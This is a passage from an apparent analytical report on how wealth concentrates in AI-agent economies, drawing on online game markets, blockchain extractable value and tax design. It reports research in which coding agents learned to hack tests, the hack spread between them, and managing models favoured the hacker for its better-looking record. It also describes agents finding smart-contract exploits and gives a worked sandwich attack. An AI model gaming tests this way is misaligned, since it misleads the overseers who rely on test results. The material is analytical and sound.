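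With k = 5 and θ = 10%, R is 0.63 when agents pass honestly 80% of the time, so the hack dies out. If they pass honestly only 40% of the time, R is 1.25 and the hack spreads. Because honest successes dilute the cheats, cheating should spread most easily where agents rarely pass honestly.

In the same experiments, Hu and colleagues had a managing agent assign tasks among four coders, one of which had learned to hack the tests. Several managing models chose the hacker more often than an otherwise similar honest coder because its test record looked better. If the coders had been paid for each task, the hacker would have received more work and income, even though the manager did not cheat. Separate reviewers reduced the number of hacks accepted but also rejected some genuine solutions.

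Copying an exploit could either spread wealth or concentrate it, as in the ten-player example. If the exploit spreads through a public ledger, many owners can use it and the first owner's advantage soon shrinks. But when it spreads only through one owner's private records, a thousand of that owner's agents may start using it at once, and all the gains go to that owner.

### Faster discovery of flaws

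The starbase bug survived for years because few players came across it and fewer understood its value. AI agents can search for such flaws systematically. In October 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues had agents examine 2,849 smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain) with no known flaws. One contract had a function meant only to estimate a user's rewards, but it credited the caller with new tokens each time. In a simulation, an agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500.

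That search was barely profitable. Scanning all the contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and uncovered two flaws worth $3,694. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reported that a later model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, could exploit all 12 recent contracts in its test, for $35 million in simulated revenue. Two months earlier, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) had found that none of five other agents could carry out a profitable exploit in any of 22 real incidents. The May result shows that operators may have little time to adjust. It does not show how many ordinary contracts are vulnerable, because real attackers had already robbed all 12 contracts in the test.

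An operator can run the same kind of agent on its own code before release, while attackers still lack access. This could partly reverse the situation Simpson describes, in which one programmer faces 100,000 players. The advantage is smaller for smart contracts whose code is public from the first day. It also depends on someone being able to fix the flaws the agent finds. Xiao and colleagues could not reach the developer of one flawed contract, and four days after their agent found the flaw, an attacker used it to take about $1,000.

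Checking the code is not enough, because the loyalty-point formula contained no programming error. The players spotted its weakness in CCP's announcement, before the update came out, and tested the idea in a spreadsheet. Before launching a new reward formula, an operator could test it by showing it to agents, giving each of them several accounts, and telling them to make as much money as possible.

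## Speed advantages and the trading rules that blunt them

A fast program can profit without exploiting a flaw in the rules, because ordinary offers are often mispriced for a moment after news arrives. Whoever accepts such an offer first usually gets all of it, so a tiny lead in speed can bring a large share of the profits. Operators have tried to reduce the profit from speed by changing when orders take effect, what they cost and how much one account may buy.

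### Why the fastest bot takes everything

Suppose a seller offers an hour of computing for $10, and news arrives that makes it worth $12. Until the seller changes the price, anyone who accepts the offer gains $2. If one bot reacts to the news in 5 milliseconds and another in 6, the first gains the $2 and the second gets nothing.

How often the faster bot wins depends on how large its average lead is compared with the random variation in each bot's delay. If the delays follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a millisecond, a bot that is 1 millisecond faster on average wins about 92% of races. If the standard deviation is 5 milliseconds, the same bot wins only 56%. A language model may take seconds to respond, so a millisecond hardly matters to an agent that relies on one. But an agent whose model answers two seconds sooner on average also wins about 92% of the time if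 each agent's delay has a standard deviation of one second. Tomašev and colleagues compare rapid bargaining between agents to high-frequency trading, in which programs trade shares within fractions of a second.

The race also forces everyone to spend. Suppose two equally fast firms split a prize of $100 a day, and a faster connection costs $30 a day. A firm that upgrades alone makes $70 while its rival makes nothing. If both upgrade, they split the prize again and keep $20 each, compared with $50 if neither does. Each firm still does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, credits this analysis to the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, who described the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) adds that competition between trading firms raised the speed needed to capture the profits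 but did not eliminate them.

A firm that can't afford the $30 has to leave, and the remaining firms divide its share. They then use past profits to buy the speed that wins future races, which is a form of wealth-attained advantage.

On the London Stock Exchange, races of this kind make up about 20% of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares, according to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026). They cost investors about half a basis point, or 50 cents on every $10,000 traded, which is a third of the effective gap between buying and selling prices. Traders who correct wrong prices are useful because they keep prices in different markets in line, as *Do backrun auctions protect traders?* (2024) points out. But correcting a price a millisecond sooner makes almost no difference to anyone else.

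### Searchers, builders and extractable value

On public blockchains, such races have run for years without an exchange to set the rules. On Ethereum, trades wait in a public queue until they enter a block, and a new block appears every 12 seconds. Programs called searchers scan the queue for profitable opportunities and send bundles of transactions, in a fixed order, to block builders. Each builder assembles a whole block and bids to have it included. The proposer, the participant whose turn it is to add a block, normally takes the highest bid.

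Extractable value is the money that someone can make by choosing which transactions enter a block and in what order. Consider an automated exchange that holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000, and sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. A user is about to spend $10,000, which would buy 90.9 tokens. A searcher can exploit this with a sandwich attack:

1. The searcher buys first, spending $5,000 on 47.6 tokens and raising the price.
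2. The user's $10,000 now buys only 82.8 tokens.
3. The searcher sells its 47.6 tokens at the higher price for $5,971.

Before fees, the searcher has gained $971 at the user's expense. But other searchers can see the same opportunity, so each offers the builder part of the gain in return for a place in the block. Builders pass on much of this money in their bids to the proposer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, traced how quickly the building business concentrated:

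| Date | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | No builder above 20% |
| September 2024 | Top two (Titan and Beaverbuild): 87.7% |
| October 2024 to August 2025 | Top three (with rsync-builder): about 90% |
| January 2026 | BuilderNet, a newer joint venture: 25.5% |

Two builders had a combined share of 87.7%, so the Herfindahl index was at least 0.38, higher than in the lone-giant economy. BuilderNet's arrival did less for competition than its share suggests, because it took over the business of Beaverbuild, one of its founders, with almost the same sources of transactions.

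The main cause of this growth was probably access to transactions that rivals could not get. Suppose the public queue is worth 1 ether, Ethereum's currency, to every builder, and one searcher sends a bundle worth another 0.1 ether to a single builder. That builder can bid 1.001 ether, beat everyone else and keep 0.099. A rival that bids 0.001 ether less earns nothing. Because an opportunity may last for only one block, other searchers then have a reason to send their bundles to the builder that wins most often, which lets it win even more often.

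Zhang and colleagues examined 164,249 order flows, each a stream of transactions sent to one program on the blockchain, from September 2023 to August 2025. Only 75 went mainly to particular builders, but those 75 brought in about 71% of all builders' revenue from trading. In trades that exploit price differences between Ethereum and outside markets, the top two flows accounted for 56% of searchers' payments to builders.

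Speed mattered less as these relationships developed. In 2022, bloXroute's fast network gave it an advantage. In 2023, builders competed on the quality of their software, but rivals could study the results on the public ledger and copy them. Exclusive order flow was harder to copy. From October 2023 to October 2024, the leading builders' market shares rose and fell with their income from exclusive order flow. Afterwards the connection weakened, and the leaders kept their positions even when this income varied. Small builders that obtained exclusive flows did not grow much.

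These correlations do not show which came first, since a growing builder also attracts order flow. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Ethereum's division of labour between builders and proposers makes concentration inevitable. That claim is stronger than their evidence supports, because they did not study a comparable market with different rules. But the pattern fits runaway concentration better than most cases in online games do. It also arose among conventional trading programs, so it does not depend on language models.

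Some networks sell the speed advantage instead of removing it. On Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, bidders compete in an auction every 60 seconds for an express lane. The winner's transactions go straight through while everyone else's wait 200 milliseconds. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) links this design to spam and to centralization. The auction lets the network collect money that firms would otherwise spend on faster connections, but a rich bidder can keep buying the lane.

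### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions, which make small speed advantages almost useless. The exchange collects all orders that arrive within a short interval, treats them as simultaneous and clears them at one price, so a bot gains nothing by arriving before others in the same batch.

It can still win if the batch closes between the two arrivals. *Libra* (2019) gives a formula for this, assuming that opportunities appear at random times and that the exchange picks a winner by chance when both bots are in the same batch:

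chance that the slower bot wins = ½ × (batch length − lead) / batch length

For a lead of 1 millisecond, the results are:

| Batch length | Slower bot's chance of winning | Average wait for a price |
|---|---|---|
| No batches | 0% | None |
| 2 milliseconds | 25% | 1 millisecond |
| 3 milliseconds | 33% | 1.5 milliseconds |
| 10 milliseconds | 45% | 5 milliseconds |
| 100 milliseconds | 49.5% | 50 milliseconds |
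| 5 seconds | 49.99% | 2.5 seconds |

A batch ten times as long as the faster agent's lead removes most of its advantage, and a much longer one adds little. A market where language-model agents' reaction times differ by two seconds would therefore need batches of about 20 seconds.

The formula also understates the benefit, because bots in the same batch can compete on price. If two bots want the computing hour that is now worth $12, they can outbid each other until the price is close to $12. Most of the $2 then goes to the seller, who also has until the end of the batch to withdraw the old offer. Neither bot has much reason to pay for a faster connection when there is so little profit left.

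The drawback of batch auctions is that no new price can form between them. Aldridge discusses evidence from Taiwan's stock exchange, which ran batch auctions until 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. After the switch, shares of small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the prices of large companies' shares became only slightly more accurate. However, faster traders got more of the gains, and individual investors in shares of smaller companies lost more than before. The auctions had evidently given slower traders some protection.

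Some European venues hold periodic auctions alongside continuous markets. The European Securities and Markets Authority found that 99.9% of the orders in these auctions took their price from a reference set elsewhere. Batch auctions of this kind work only as long as another market keeps producing prices. In Aldridge's own simulation, total benefits to traders were 52% higher on an ordinary open exchange than in batch auctions.

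None of this rules out short batches. Taiwan had cut its interval from 25 seconds to 5 by 2014, but 5 seconds is still far longer than needed to neutralize a race between millisecond bots. A 100-millisecond batch would have given nearly the same protection with a fiftieth of the delay. The delay would matter even less to agents buying data or computing for tasks that can wait a second. But *Minimalist Market Design* reported in 2024 that no major exchange had adopted the proposal.

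Ethereum also groups trades into batches, but sandwich attacks work there because trades within a block take place one after another at different prices. If everyone in the block traded at the same price, the searcher in the example would buy and sell its tokens for the same amount and gain nothing. Preventing these attacks therefore depends on a single price and an operator that cannot choose the order to suit itself.

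### Order fees and price steps in EVE Online

In EVE Online, traders gained an advantage by constantly updating their prices. A seller could undercut the best offer by 0.01 ISK, even on an item worth millions, and go to the front of the queue. Each order had to stand for five minutes before its owner could change it, but traders with many orders could always update another one. Success depended on how long a person or program could keep updating orders.

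In *Broker Relations* (2020), EVE Online's operator announced a limit of four significant figures on prices, among several changes that took effect on 10 March of that year. Just above 1 million ISK, for example, the smallest price step became 1,000 ISK. A seller who wants to sell first now has to undercut the lowest offer by at least 0.01% to 0.1%, depending on the price, which is still very little.

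The new charge for changing an order was more important. It depends on the whole price and not just on the size of the change:

fee = broker rate × any increase in price + (1 − discount) × broker rate × new price

With a broker rate of 3% and a discount of 60%, a trader pays 60,000 ISK to list an item for 2 million, then 1.2% of the new price for every cut. If the trader hoped to make 200,000 ISK before fees, the listing fee and about six cuts would use up the profit. A bot that cut the price by 1,000 ISK a hundred times would pay 2.34 million ISK in fees to lower it to 1.9 million.

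Most traders would hardly notice the charge. In the 30 days that the operator examined, about 94% of orders never changed, and fewer than 1.3% changed more than eight times. Some of these changed hundreds of times, in patterns that were probably not human. The operator forecast that constant updating would bankrupt such traders, but it published these figures two weeks before the launch, so the forecast was untested.

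Players had doubts about these rules. In the forum discussion, also titled *Broker Relations*, one called the price steps irrelevant and complained that the fee punished human traders as much as bots, which would simply include it in their calculations. The complaint is partly right, because a bot can work out when an update is worth the fee, perhaps better than a person can. But a bot can no longer win just by updating its orders around the clock, so success depends less on constant attention and more on judging when to update. Among AI agents, that could favour owners of better models.

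Experienced characters also get a larger discount, up to 75% compared with 50% for beginners, so the fee still gives them an edge. Some traders had avoided fees by trading at player-owned stations, whose owners could charge themselves and their friends nothing. The operator therefore set a minimum fee of 1% at these stations and destroyed half of it. Station owners who trade at their own stations get the other half back, so they effectively pay 0.5%.

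### Purchase limits in RuneScape

The online game RuneScape limits how much an account can buy, so a fast trader can take only part of a cheap supply. *The Grand Exchange*, the announcement that launched the game's central market of the same name in 2007, describes a different safeguard, which kept every trade within about 5% of an official market price. This made it hard to push prices up suddenly, but such a price limit can also prevent honest trades when an item's real value moves faster than its official price.

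An older version of the game, Old School RuneScape, got its own exchange in 2015 without the price band. According to Old School RuneScape's *The Grand Exchange* (2015), the operator, Jagex, kept purchase limits to discourage players from "monopolising critical items". Jagex set the limits low at first because players could now offer any price, which made manipulation easier. It also told players to report attempts to control an item's supply and said it would look for manipulation itself.

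The buying limit on each item resets after four hours, as RuneScape's *Road to Restoration* confirms. GE Tracker's guide for traders, *How GE limits work on Old School RuneScape*, gives the example of abyssal whips, a weapon with a limit of 70. If someone offers 1,000 whips far below their value, the fastest buyer can take only 70 before others get a chance. A single account can still collect 420 a day by buying repeatedly, so the limit slows attempts to corner the market more than it prevents them.

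Purchase limits can also hinder ordinary buyers. In 2026, Jagex raised several limits because players were using items faster than they could buy them. The limit for darts rose from 1,000 to 25,000 and the limit for potions from 1,000 to 2,500, according to RuneScape's *Road to Restoration GE Improvements Preview*. The market now also shows players when their allowance resets. In Old School RuneScape, Jagex plans to allow much larger payments but keep the purchase limits, according to RuneNation's *GE Improvements*. Jagex promised to monitor the higher limits, but its announcements include no data on whether purchase limits reduced manipulation or concentration.

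The biggest weakness is that each account has its own allowance. According to GE Tracker, players can use extra accounts to get around the limit without breaking the rules. With 100 accounts, one owner could buy all 1,000 whips at once. Jagex introduced the limits to stop organised groups of traders, according to GE Tracker, but such groups already have many accounts. The limits therefore work best against lone traders, who are the least likely to corner a market.

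### Untradeable fees in Path of Exile

The operator of the fantasy game Path of Exile long kept trade inconvenient on purpose. Players could search for items on websites, but then had to contact the seller and meet in the game. The game's *Trade Manifesto* defended this in 2017. A regular player might collect a handful of Exalted Orbs, a valuable currency, in a season, while a heavy trader could collect hundreds. The *Trade Manifesto* argued that easier trade would widen that gap, and that a few bots that could buy instantly would greatly affect the whole economy.

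In 2024 the company added a fast currency exchange but charged players gold to use it. Players earn gold by playing and cannot trade it. Mein-MMO's *Path of Exile finally introduces gold* reports that the fee was meant to keep bots from trading endlessly. The game director, Mark Roberts, explained in a video summarised in GamingBolt's *Path of Exile's Currency Exchange Market is Not Available in Standard Leagues* (2024) that each player could have ten open exchanges at a time and that cancelling one did not return the gold.

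The fee sets a speed limit that fast software cannot raise:

trades per hour = gold earned per hour / gold fee per trade

If an account earns 60,000 gold an hour and each trade costs 500 gold, it can make 120 trades an hour on average, whether it reacts in a millisecond or a minute. Money from earlier trades can't pay for more trades, as it could if the fee were charged in ordinary money.

The limit weakens as gold becomes easier to earn, and Roberts said that earning it becomes "trivial" late in the game. A bot that can play the game can also earn gold around the clock. Moestitia (2025) reports in *Last Minute Patch Note Changes to Gold* that a later update increased the gold in each stack by 15% and lowered some trading fees. These changes helped honest players, but they also raised the limit on how fast everyone else could trade.

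Rich players can also buy gold indirectly. In *Currency Exchange annoyances and incoherent gold costs*, a player describes groups that charge others to join them on profitable expeditions. Some charged one divine orb (another valuable currency) for every 600,000 gold that a customer could collect, so gold had a market price even though it never passed between players. The protection would weaken further if a shopkeeper bought tradable goods for gold, because bots could then convert their profits into gold directly.

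The company kept the idea for trading items in Path of Exile 2. PoE2 Wiki's *Asynchronous trading* says that buyers there pay a gold fee that the seller does not receive. None of these accounts measures the effect on bots or on the gap between traders and other players. In an agent economy, the nearest equivalent would be credits that agents earn by completing useful work and spend on trading. Someone would have to check that the work was real, or agents would fake it as traders on LooksRare faked their volume.

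### Closing Diablo III's auction house

Blizzard Entertainment went further and closed the market. Its game Diablo III had two auction houses, one for gold and one for real money. On 17 September 2013, the company announced that it would shut both on 18 March 2014, according to PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 auction house closing in March 2014* (2013).

Hight explained in *Diablo III Auction House Update* that the auction houses were closing because they let players buy equipment they were supposed to get by killing monsters. He did not mention concentration, bots or cartels, so the closure is not evidence that any of these had become unmanageable.

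The closure removed a convenient and secure way to trade that many players around the world used. Blizzard had built the auction houses for that purpose. The company also had to make sure players could find good equipment without a market. HotHardware's *Blizzard Puts Fun Before Profit, Kills Diablo 3's Auction Houses* argued that the closure could work only with an enormous overhaul of how the game distributed items. Blizzard was already developing one, called Loot 2.0. Hight gave no figures for this work or for the revenue the company would lose.

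That remedy suits a game in which trade is optional. It would defeat the purpose of an agent economy built for trade, and agents on a public blockchain could trade elsewhere.

### Which rules depend on knowing the owner

Some of these rules still work when one owner has a thousand accounts, while others become almost useless:

| Rule | Does the operator need to know who owns an account? |
|---|---|
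| Batch auction that sells to the highest bidder | No, because extra accounts do not make a bid higher |
| Batch auction that picks among equal bids at random | Yes, because every account adds a chance to win |
| Fee for changing an order | No, unless the owner also receives the fee |
| Larger price steps | No, because the step is the same for every account |
| Purchase limit | Yes, because every account adds an allowance |
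| Limit on open orders | Yes, for the same reason |
| Fee in an untradeable currency | No, if every account has to earn its own |

Even in a well-designed batch auction, an owner can gain an advantage by entering many bots. If an owner enters nine bots against one rival and all ten bid the same price, a random draw gives the owner a 90% chance of winning. The exchange can avoid this by dividing the goods in proportion to the size of each order, so that nine small orders get no more than one large order of the same total size. Owners could then exaggerate how much they want, unless the exchange makes them pay for everything they are allotted.

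## Taxes, sinks and redistribution

How a tax affects concentration depends on what the operator does with the revenue. In the lone-giant economy, where one agent holds 55 units and nine agents hold 5 each, a 10% levy on every balance raises 10 units. If the operator destroys them, the giant has 49.5 of the remaining 90 units, which is still 55%. If the operator divides them equally, each agent gets 1 unit back, and the giant's share falls to 50.5%.

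Repeating the levy widens the difference. After ten rounds, the giant holds about 26% of all units if the levy is returned in equal shares. If the operator destroys the levy instead, the giant still holds 55%, and the economy has shrunk to about 35 units. Boghosian and colleagues found that wealth condenses when redistribution (χ) is weaker than wealth-attained advantage (ζ). A proportional levy that the operator destroys does not increase χ.

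### RuneScape's exchange tax

Game operators usually destroy the money they collect because their main concern is inflation. Compton (2019), in *Managing Virtual Economies*, points out that governments normally spend their tax revenue, which puts the money back into circulation. A game operator doesn't need the revenue and can remove it permanently.

In December 2021, Jagex introduced a 1% tax on sales through Old School RuneScape's Grand Exchange. It raised the rate to 2% in May 2025, according to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Grand Exchange*. A percentage tax destroys more money as the supply grows, so with a steady inflow the supply eventually stops growing at

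money supply = coins created per day / (share of coins spent per day × tax rate)

Suppose the game creates 100 million coins a day and players spend a tenth of all coins on the exchange each day. A 1% tax then holds the supply at 100 billion coins, and a 2% tax at 50 billion. If players find faster ways to earn coins, the limit rises in proportion.

Jagex uses part of the tax revenue to remove items from the game. Its release notes, reproduced on SteamDB, describe a program that buys selected expensive items from players and deletes them. The program stops buying an item when it reaches that item's daily quota or runs out of tax money. By May 2025 it had deleted 399 twisted bows (a rare weapon), 54,000 blowpipes and 253,000 occult necklaces, among other things. The items in this partial list would have cost about 5.9 trillion coins at more recent prices. A Jagex developer estimated that the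 program had left well over half of the tax unspent, so those coins disappeared.

The purchases counteract the tax in one respect by putting coins back into circulation. They keep the price of expensive equipment from falling but do not prevent general inflation. They may also increase inequality, since anyone who sells fish on the exchange helps pay for purchases that support the value of rich players' weapons.

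Jagex caps the tax at 5 million coins per item, which makes it lightest on the most valuable goods:

| Sale price (coins) | Tax at 1% | Tax at 2% | Effective rate since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 2 million | 2.00% |
| 400 million | 4 million | 5 million | 1.25% |
| 870 million | 5 million | 5 million | 0.57% |
| 1.6 billion | 5 million | 5 million | 0.31% |

The tax on items worth more than 500 million coins, such as the twisted bow at about 1.6 billion, had already reached the cap, so doubling the rate did not change it. A higher cap might have raised little, because players can avoid the tax by trading directly. The release notes mention this option for someone selling a bow for 870 million.

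Jagex says the goal of the 2025 tax increase "isn't to punish trade" but to keep the economy sustainable, according to PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party*. Some players protested, including one who dropped 28 teacups at the end of a pier. Jagex lets players vote on many changes but not on this one, according to GamesRadar+'s *Defying the British dev behind their MMO's casual doubling of our taxes*. Another player wanted to tax everything in players' banks, starting at 2% for those with 100 million coins and rising to 50% for owners of all three of the rarest items.

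### Taxing trade, income or holdings

A tax like the one that player suggested would affect concentration differently from a sales tax. The following table applies four charges once to the lone-giant economy. In the last row, each of the nine small agents sells goods worth 5 units to the others, and the giant doesn't trade.

| Charge | Units raised | Giant's share if the operator destroys the money | Giant's share if the operator returns it equally |
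|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit from every agent | 10 | 60.0% | 55.0% |
| 10% of every balance | 10 | 55.0% | 50.5% |
| 20% of any balance above 10 units | 9 | 50.5% | 46.9% |
| 10% of every sale | 4.5 | 57.6% | 55.5% |

The progressive charge in the third row reduces the giant's share even if the operator destroys the money, because only the giant pays. The sales tax increases the giant's share in both cases, so it is a poor tool against hoarders. If the operator destroys the proceeds, the giant's idle balance becomes a larger part of the remaining money, and if the operator returns them, the giant gets a tenth of a tax it did not pay.

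An income tax slows the growth of a fortune without stopping it. Suppose an owner's capital earns 5% a month. It doubles in about 14 months untaxed and in about 28 with a 50% income tax. A holding tax of just under 5% a month, charged on everything the owner has, would stop the growth. The income tax also makes it harder for newcomers to catch up with owners who became rich before it began.

A holding tax needs a value for every asset, because if it covers only money balances, owners can move their wealth into goods, names or computing reservations. Self-assessed charges are one way to value these assets. If rates are progressive, an owner can also spread a fortune over many accounts to stay in the lowest band. A flat rate on all holdings removes this incentive, and it still reduces concentration if the operator returns the revenue to owners in equal shares.

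### Charges that rise with crowding

An operator can also charge more for an activity in places where a lot of it is already going on. EVE Online once limited production by giving each factory a fixed number of slots, while the fee for a job was too small to matter. In July 2014, CCP removed the slots and introduced a new charge. EVE Online's *EVE Industry* gives the formula for manufacturing, before discounts and taxes:

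charge = value of materials × √(job-hours in the solar system / job-hours in the whole game)

The game counts the hours over the previous 28 days. For a ship that needs materials worth 200 million ISK, the charge is:

| Solar system's share of all production | Rate | Charge for the ship |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 2 million ISK |
| 0.04% | 2% | 4 million ISK |
| 0.25% | 5% | 10 million ISK |
| 2.5% | 16% | 32 million ISK |

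The last row corresponds to the busiest system in data CCP collected before the change. CCP Greyscale (2014) explains in *The Price of Change* that the designers had also tried a simulated market with the game as the seller. They rejected it because prices in a system kept rising until a significant number of players moved away.

The crowding charge was meant to spread production out. In a statement reproduced in EN24's *Dev Post* (2014), the developer CCP Fozzie said that draining ISK was not its main aim. He argued that without either slots or a crowding charge, the best choice would almost always be to build everything at one starbase in Jita, the main trading hub. He preferred a charge to a fixed limit because a limit does not adjust as the population grows and sometimes stops players from doing what they want, however much they would pay.

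The charge depends on how much work takes place in a system, not on who does it, so an owner cannot reduce it by using more accounts but can reduce it by spreading work across more systems. An owner with 4% of all production pays a rate of 20% if all of that work takes place in one otherwise empty system, and 5% if it is spread evenly over sixteen such systems. The owner's share of production is the same in both cases, so the charge reduces crowding without necessarily reducing concentration. A newcomer with a small workshop also pays the same rate as a large producer in the same system.

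Some features of the charge favoured large groups. Certain player-run stations halved it, and alliances that held territory were best placed to have one. The formula also measures activity in hours but sets the charge by value, so an owner could in principle drive up a rival's costs by running long, cheap jobs in the same system.

CCP later applied the same idea to a faucet. Players earn bounties for killing computer-controlled pirates, and since November 2020 each system in the game's lawless regions has had its own bounty multiplier. According to EVE Online's *CONCORD introduces the Dynamic Bounty System* (2020), the multiplier falls when players kill many pirates there, rises when players fight each other, and returns to a middle value when the system is empty. CCP did not publish the formula. It wanted large corporations to need more territory to maintain their income, which would stretch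 their defences and help smaller groups. However, a strong alliance could take that territory from a weaker one, as the CFC did when the valuable moon minerals changed.

Operators of agent economies could charge for crowded servers or popular time slots in a similar way. Prices based on a 28-day average would adjust too slowly, because agents can move their work in seconds and would overload quiet servers before prices there rose. A much shorter average would respond faster, but agents that all saw the same low price might then rush from one server to the next.

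### Effort and exit

Taxes can reduce concentration at the cost of making participants work less or leave. A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez is the usual starting point for weighing the two. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, state it as

tax rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

The rate applies to the next dollar earned at a given income. G is how much society values an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a is higher when very large incomes are rarer. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which taxable income falls when the share people keep of each extra dollar falls by 1%. With G = 0.2 and a = 1.5, the best rate falls from 57% to 21% as e rises from 0.4 to 2.

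The formula treats e as fixed, although people's responses may change with the tax. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) therefore let a program learn tax rates by trial and error while simulated agents learned how to respond. The agents gathered materials, traded and built houses over ten tax years, and the program divided all the revenue equally among them. In a world with four agents, the program's taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 12% compared with the Saez formula. An earlier version of the paper (2020) reported 16%.

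The agents also learned ways to reduce their tax bills, but the program's policy still did better than the formula. In a much simpler economy where each agent made only one decision, the program and the formula produced nearly the same rates. This supports the view that the program's advantage in the fuller economy came from modelling trade and behaviour over time.

Researchers have since replaced the trained programs with language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner increased equality without a large loss of output. Karten and colleagues used language models for both the planner and 100 workers, whose skills they matched to US income data. The planner set tax rates for seven income brackets and changed the rates only after the workers had adjusted.

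The planner achieved 62% of the best possible welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps and 90% when it waited 128 steps. Workers needed about 120 steps to settle after each change, so shorter waits meant that each policy was evaluated before workers had finished adjusting to it. An operator that adjusts taxes daily could make the same mistake if agents take a week to change their strategies. The comparison with the Saez formula is less clear, because the paper describes the planner's result as better in one place and similar in another.

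The workers' attitudes to tax came partly from their prompts. One prompt described an entrepreneur who saw higher taxes as a punishment for success. An agent that only maximises its balance has no such feelings, but it will stop when a task no longer makes a profit. Suppose a task earns $1 and requires $0.50 of computing. A 40% tax on receipts leaves $0.60, so the agent carries on, while a 60% tax leaves $0.40 and it stops. If the operator taxed profit instead, the agent would keep working at any rate below 100%. Taxing profit therefore discourages less work, but the operator has to check the costs that owners report.

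Agents that leave to avoid a tax may be a greater problem than agents that work less because of it. Neither of these simulations lets agents take their money to another economy, which owners in an open economy can do. If the giant in the lone-giant economy leaves to avoid a 10% levy, the revenue falls from 10 units to 4.5. The ledger then lists nine agents with 5 units each and a Gini coefficient of 0, although the giant's owner is as rich as before. An operator that sees inequality fall after a tax should check whether the richest owners have left.

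There is little direct evidence on how many participants leave because of such charges. In *CONCORD introduces the Dynamic Bounty System*, a forum discussion of EVE Online's bounty changes, one player promised to cancel at once if a system's multiplier ever fell to 50%. Players often make such threats, but leaving a game means losing friends and years of progress. An agent's owner may lose only a small transfer fee by leaving, so e could be much higher in an agent economy and the best tax rate lower.

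### Progressive taxes on AITRAP

Lei and Lei studied a progressive tax on AITRAP, a live platform for AI agents. The platform opened in October 2026 with 22 seats, each run by a different language model, mostly from the major Chinese developers. The agents earn credits by posting pieces of reasoning, called nodes, that build on earlier nodes. They produced about 96,000 nodes in roughly nine days.

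The platform taxes each day's earnings at 25% on the first 200 credits, 50% on the next 200 and 75% on everything above that. An agent that earns 318 credits in a day pays 50 on the first 200 and 59 on the rest, or 109 in total. The count starts again at midnight, so an agent can reduce its tax by spreading its earnings over several days. An agent that earns 800 credits in one day pays 450, but one that earns 400 on each of two days pays 300.

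The distribution of activity changed sharply during the study:

| Share of activity scores | 19 October | 25 October |
|---|---|---|
| Top four seats | 97.2% | 49.4% |
| Seats ranked fifth to tenth | at most 2.8% | about 43% |
| Other twelve seats | at most 1.9% | 7% to 8% |

The top ten still held at least 92% between them, so the change mainly benefited the seats just below the leaders. Lei and Lei consider it possible that some seats belong to the same owner, in which case the top-four share on 25 October was 56.7%. Lei and Lei did not archive the data behind their two top-four figures, so others cannot check either figure.

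The progressive tax had become milder just before activity spread more evenly, so it is not an obvious explanation. Until 19 October, its rates were 0%, 50%, 95% and 98%. The highest rate then fell to 75%, while the lowest rose to 25%. Two days later, the platform increased the rewards for several kinds of node, in one case from 10 to 50 credits. At the same time, it replaced some agents' fixed preference for extending an existing line of reasoning with a rule that let them choose their next action more widely. Any of these changes could have spread activity more evenly, and the data are not sufficient to separate their effects.

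The scores measure activity, not credits, so the tax could affect them only by changing what agents did. It also applied mainly to one side of the market. An agent paid tax when it wrote a node, but the creator of the earlier node kept gaining in direct proportion to the number of agents that built on it. One seat had a score of 7,782 with only eight nodes. Lei and Lei suggest that this gap in the tax may explain why the top ten kept their position. Rather than simply share out the revenue, the platform refunded 90% of the tax on a node the first time an agent continued it, even if that agent had written the node itself.

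The announced rules also differed from those the platform applied. AITRAP promised a tenfold reward for continuing a long line of reasoning. The code contained a bonus of 180 credits, but with four conditions, one of which was that no other agent had already continued the same node. Lei and Lei found 354 cases that met all four conditions, but the platform paid the bonus in only 36 of them. It never paid in the 301 cases where no other agent later built on the new node. Agents that met the conditions therefore received an average of about 18 credits from the bonus.

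The platform's public list of rules also still gave the old rewards after they had changed, and from late November the platform credited 100 for every type of node, whatever the list specified. An agent that relies on the published rules will plan badly, while an owner who can afford hundreds of test transactions can find out the actual rewards, so poor documentation can become another advantage for the rich. An operator could reduce this advantage by publishing the settlement code, or by running test payments after every update and comparing the results with the announcement.

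Lei Zhenbing, the first author, built the platform and posted three test nodes on it during the study. Lei and Lei disclose this, and they had another agent check their claims against the public data. The agent confirmed two of four predictions, partly confirmed a third and rejected the fourth. AITRAP is useful evidence that activity among agents can spread out within a week, but not that a progressive tax caused it. A better test would have changed only the tax, and for only some of the seats.

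### Seasonal resets

A full reset is the most extreme form of redistribution. Path of Exile opens a new league every few months, where all players start with nothing. When a league ends, their characters and possessions move to a permanent league, so players keep what they earned but cannot use it to dominate the next new league. This probably makes the reset easier to accept than confiscation.

Resets limit how long an advantage can compound. If one owner's wealth grows 1% a day faster than another's, the first is about 38 times as rich after a year. With a reset every 90 days, the ratio never exceeds about 2.4. But if the difference is 1% an hour, as could happen among agents that trade constantly, the ratio reaches 2.4 in less than four days, so resets timed for human players would be far too infrequent.

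A reset removes accumulated wealth but not better models, faster connections or more copies, so the same owners may win again. An operator can find out why wealth is concentrated by calculating rank persistence from the end of one season to the end of the next. If it is near 0, luck or early gains probably decided who became rich. If it is near 1, the leaders have an advantage that taxing their balances would not remove.

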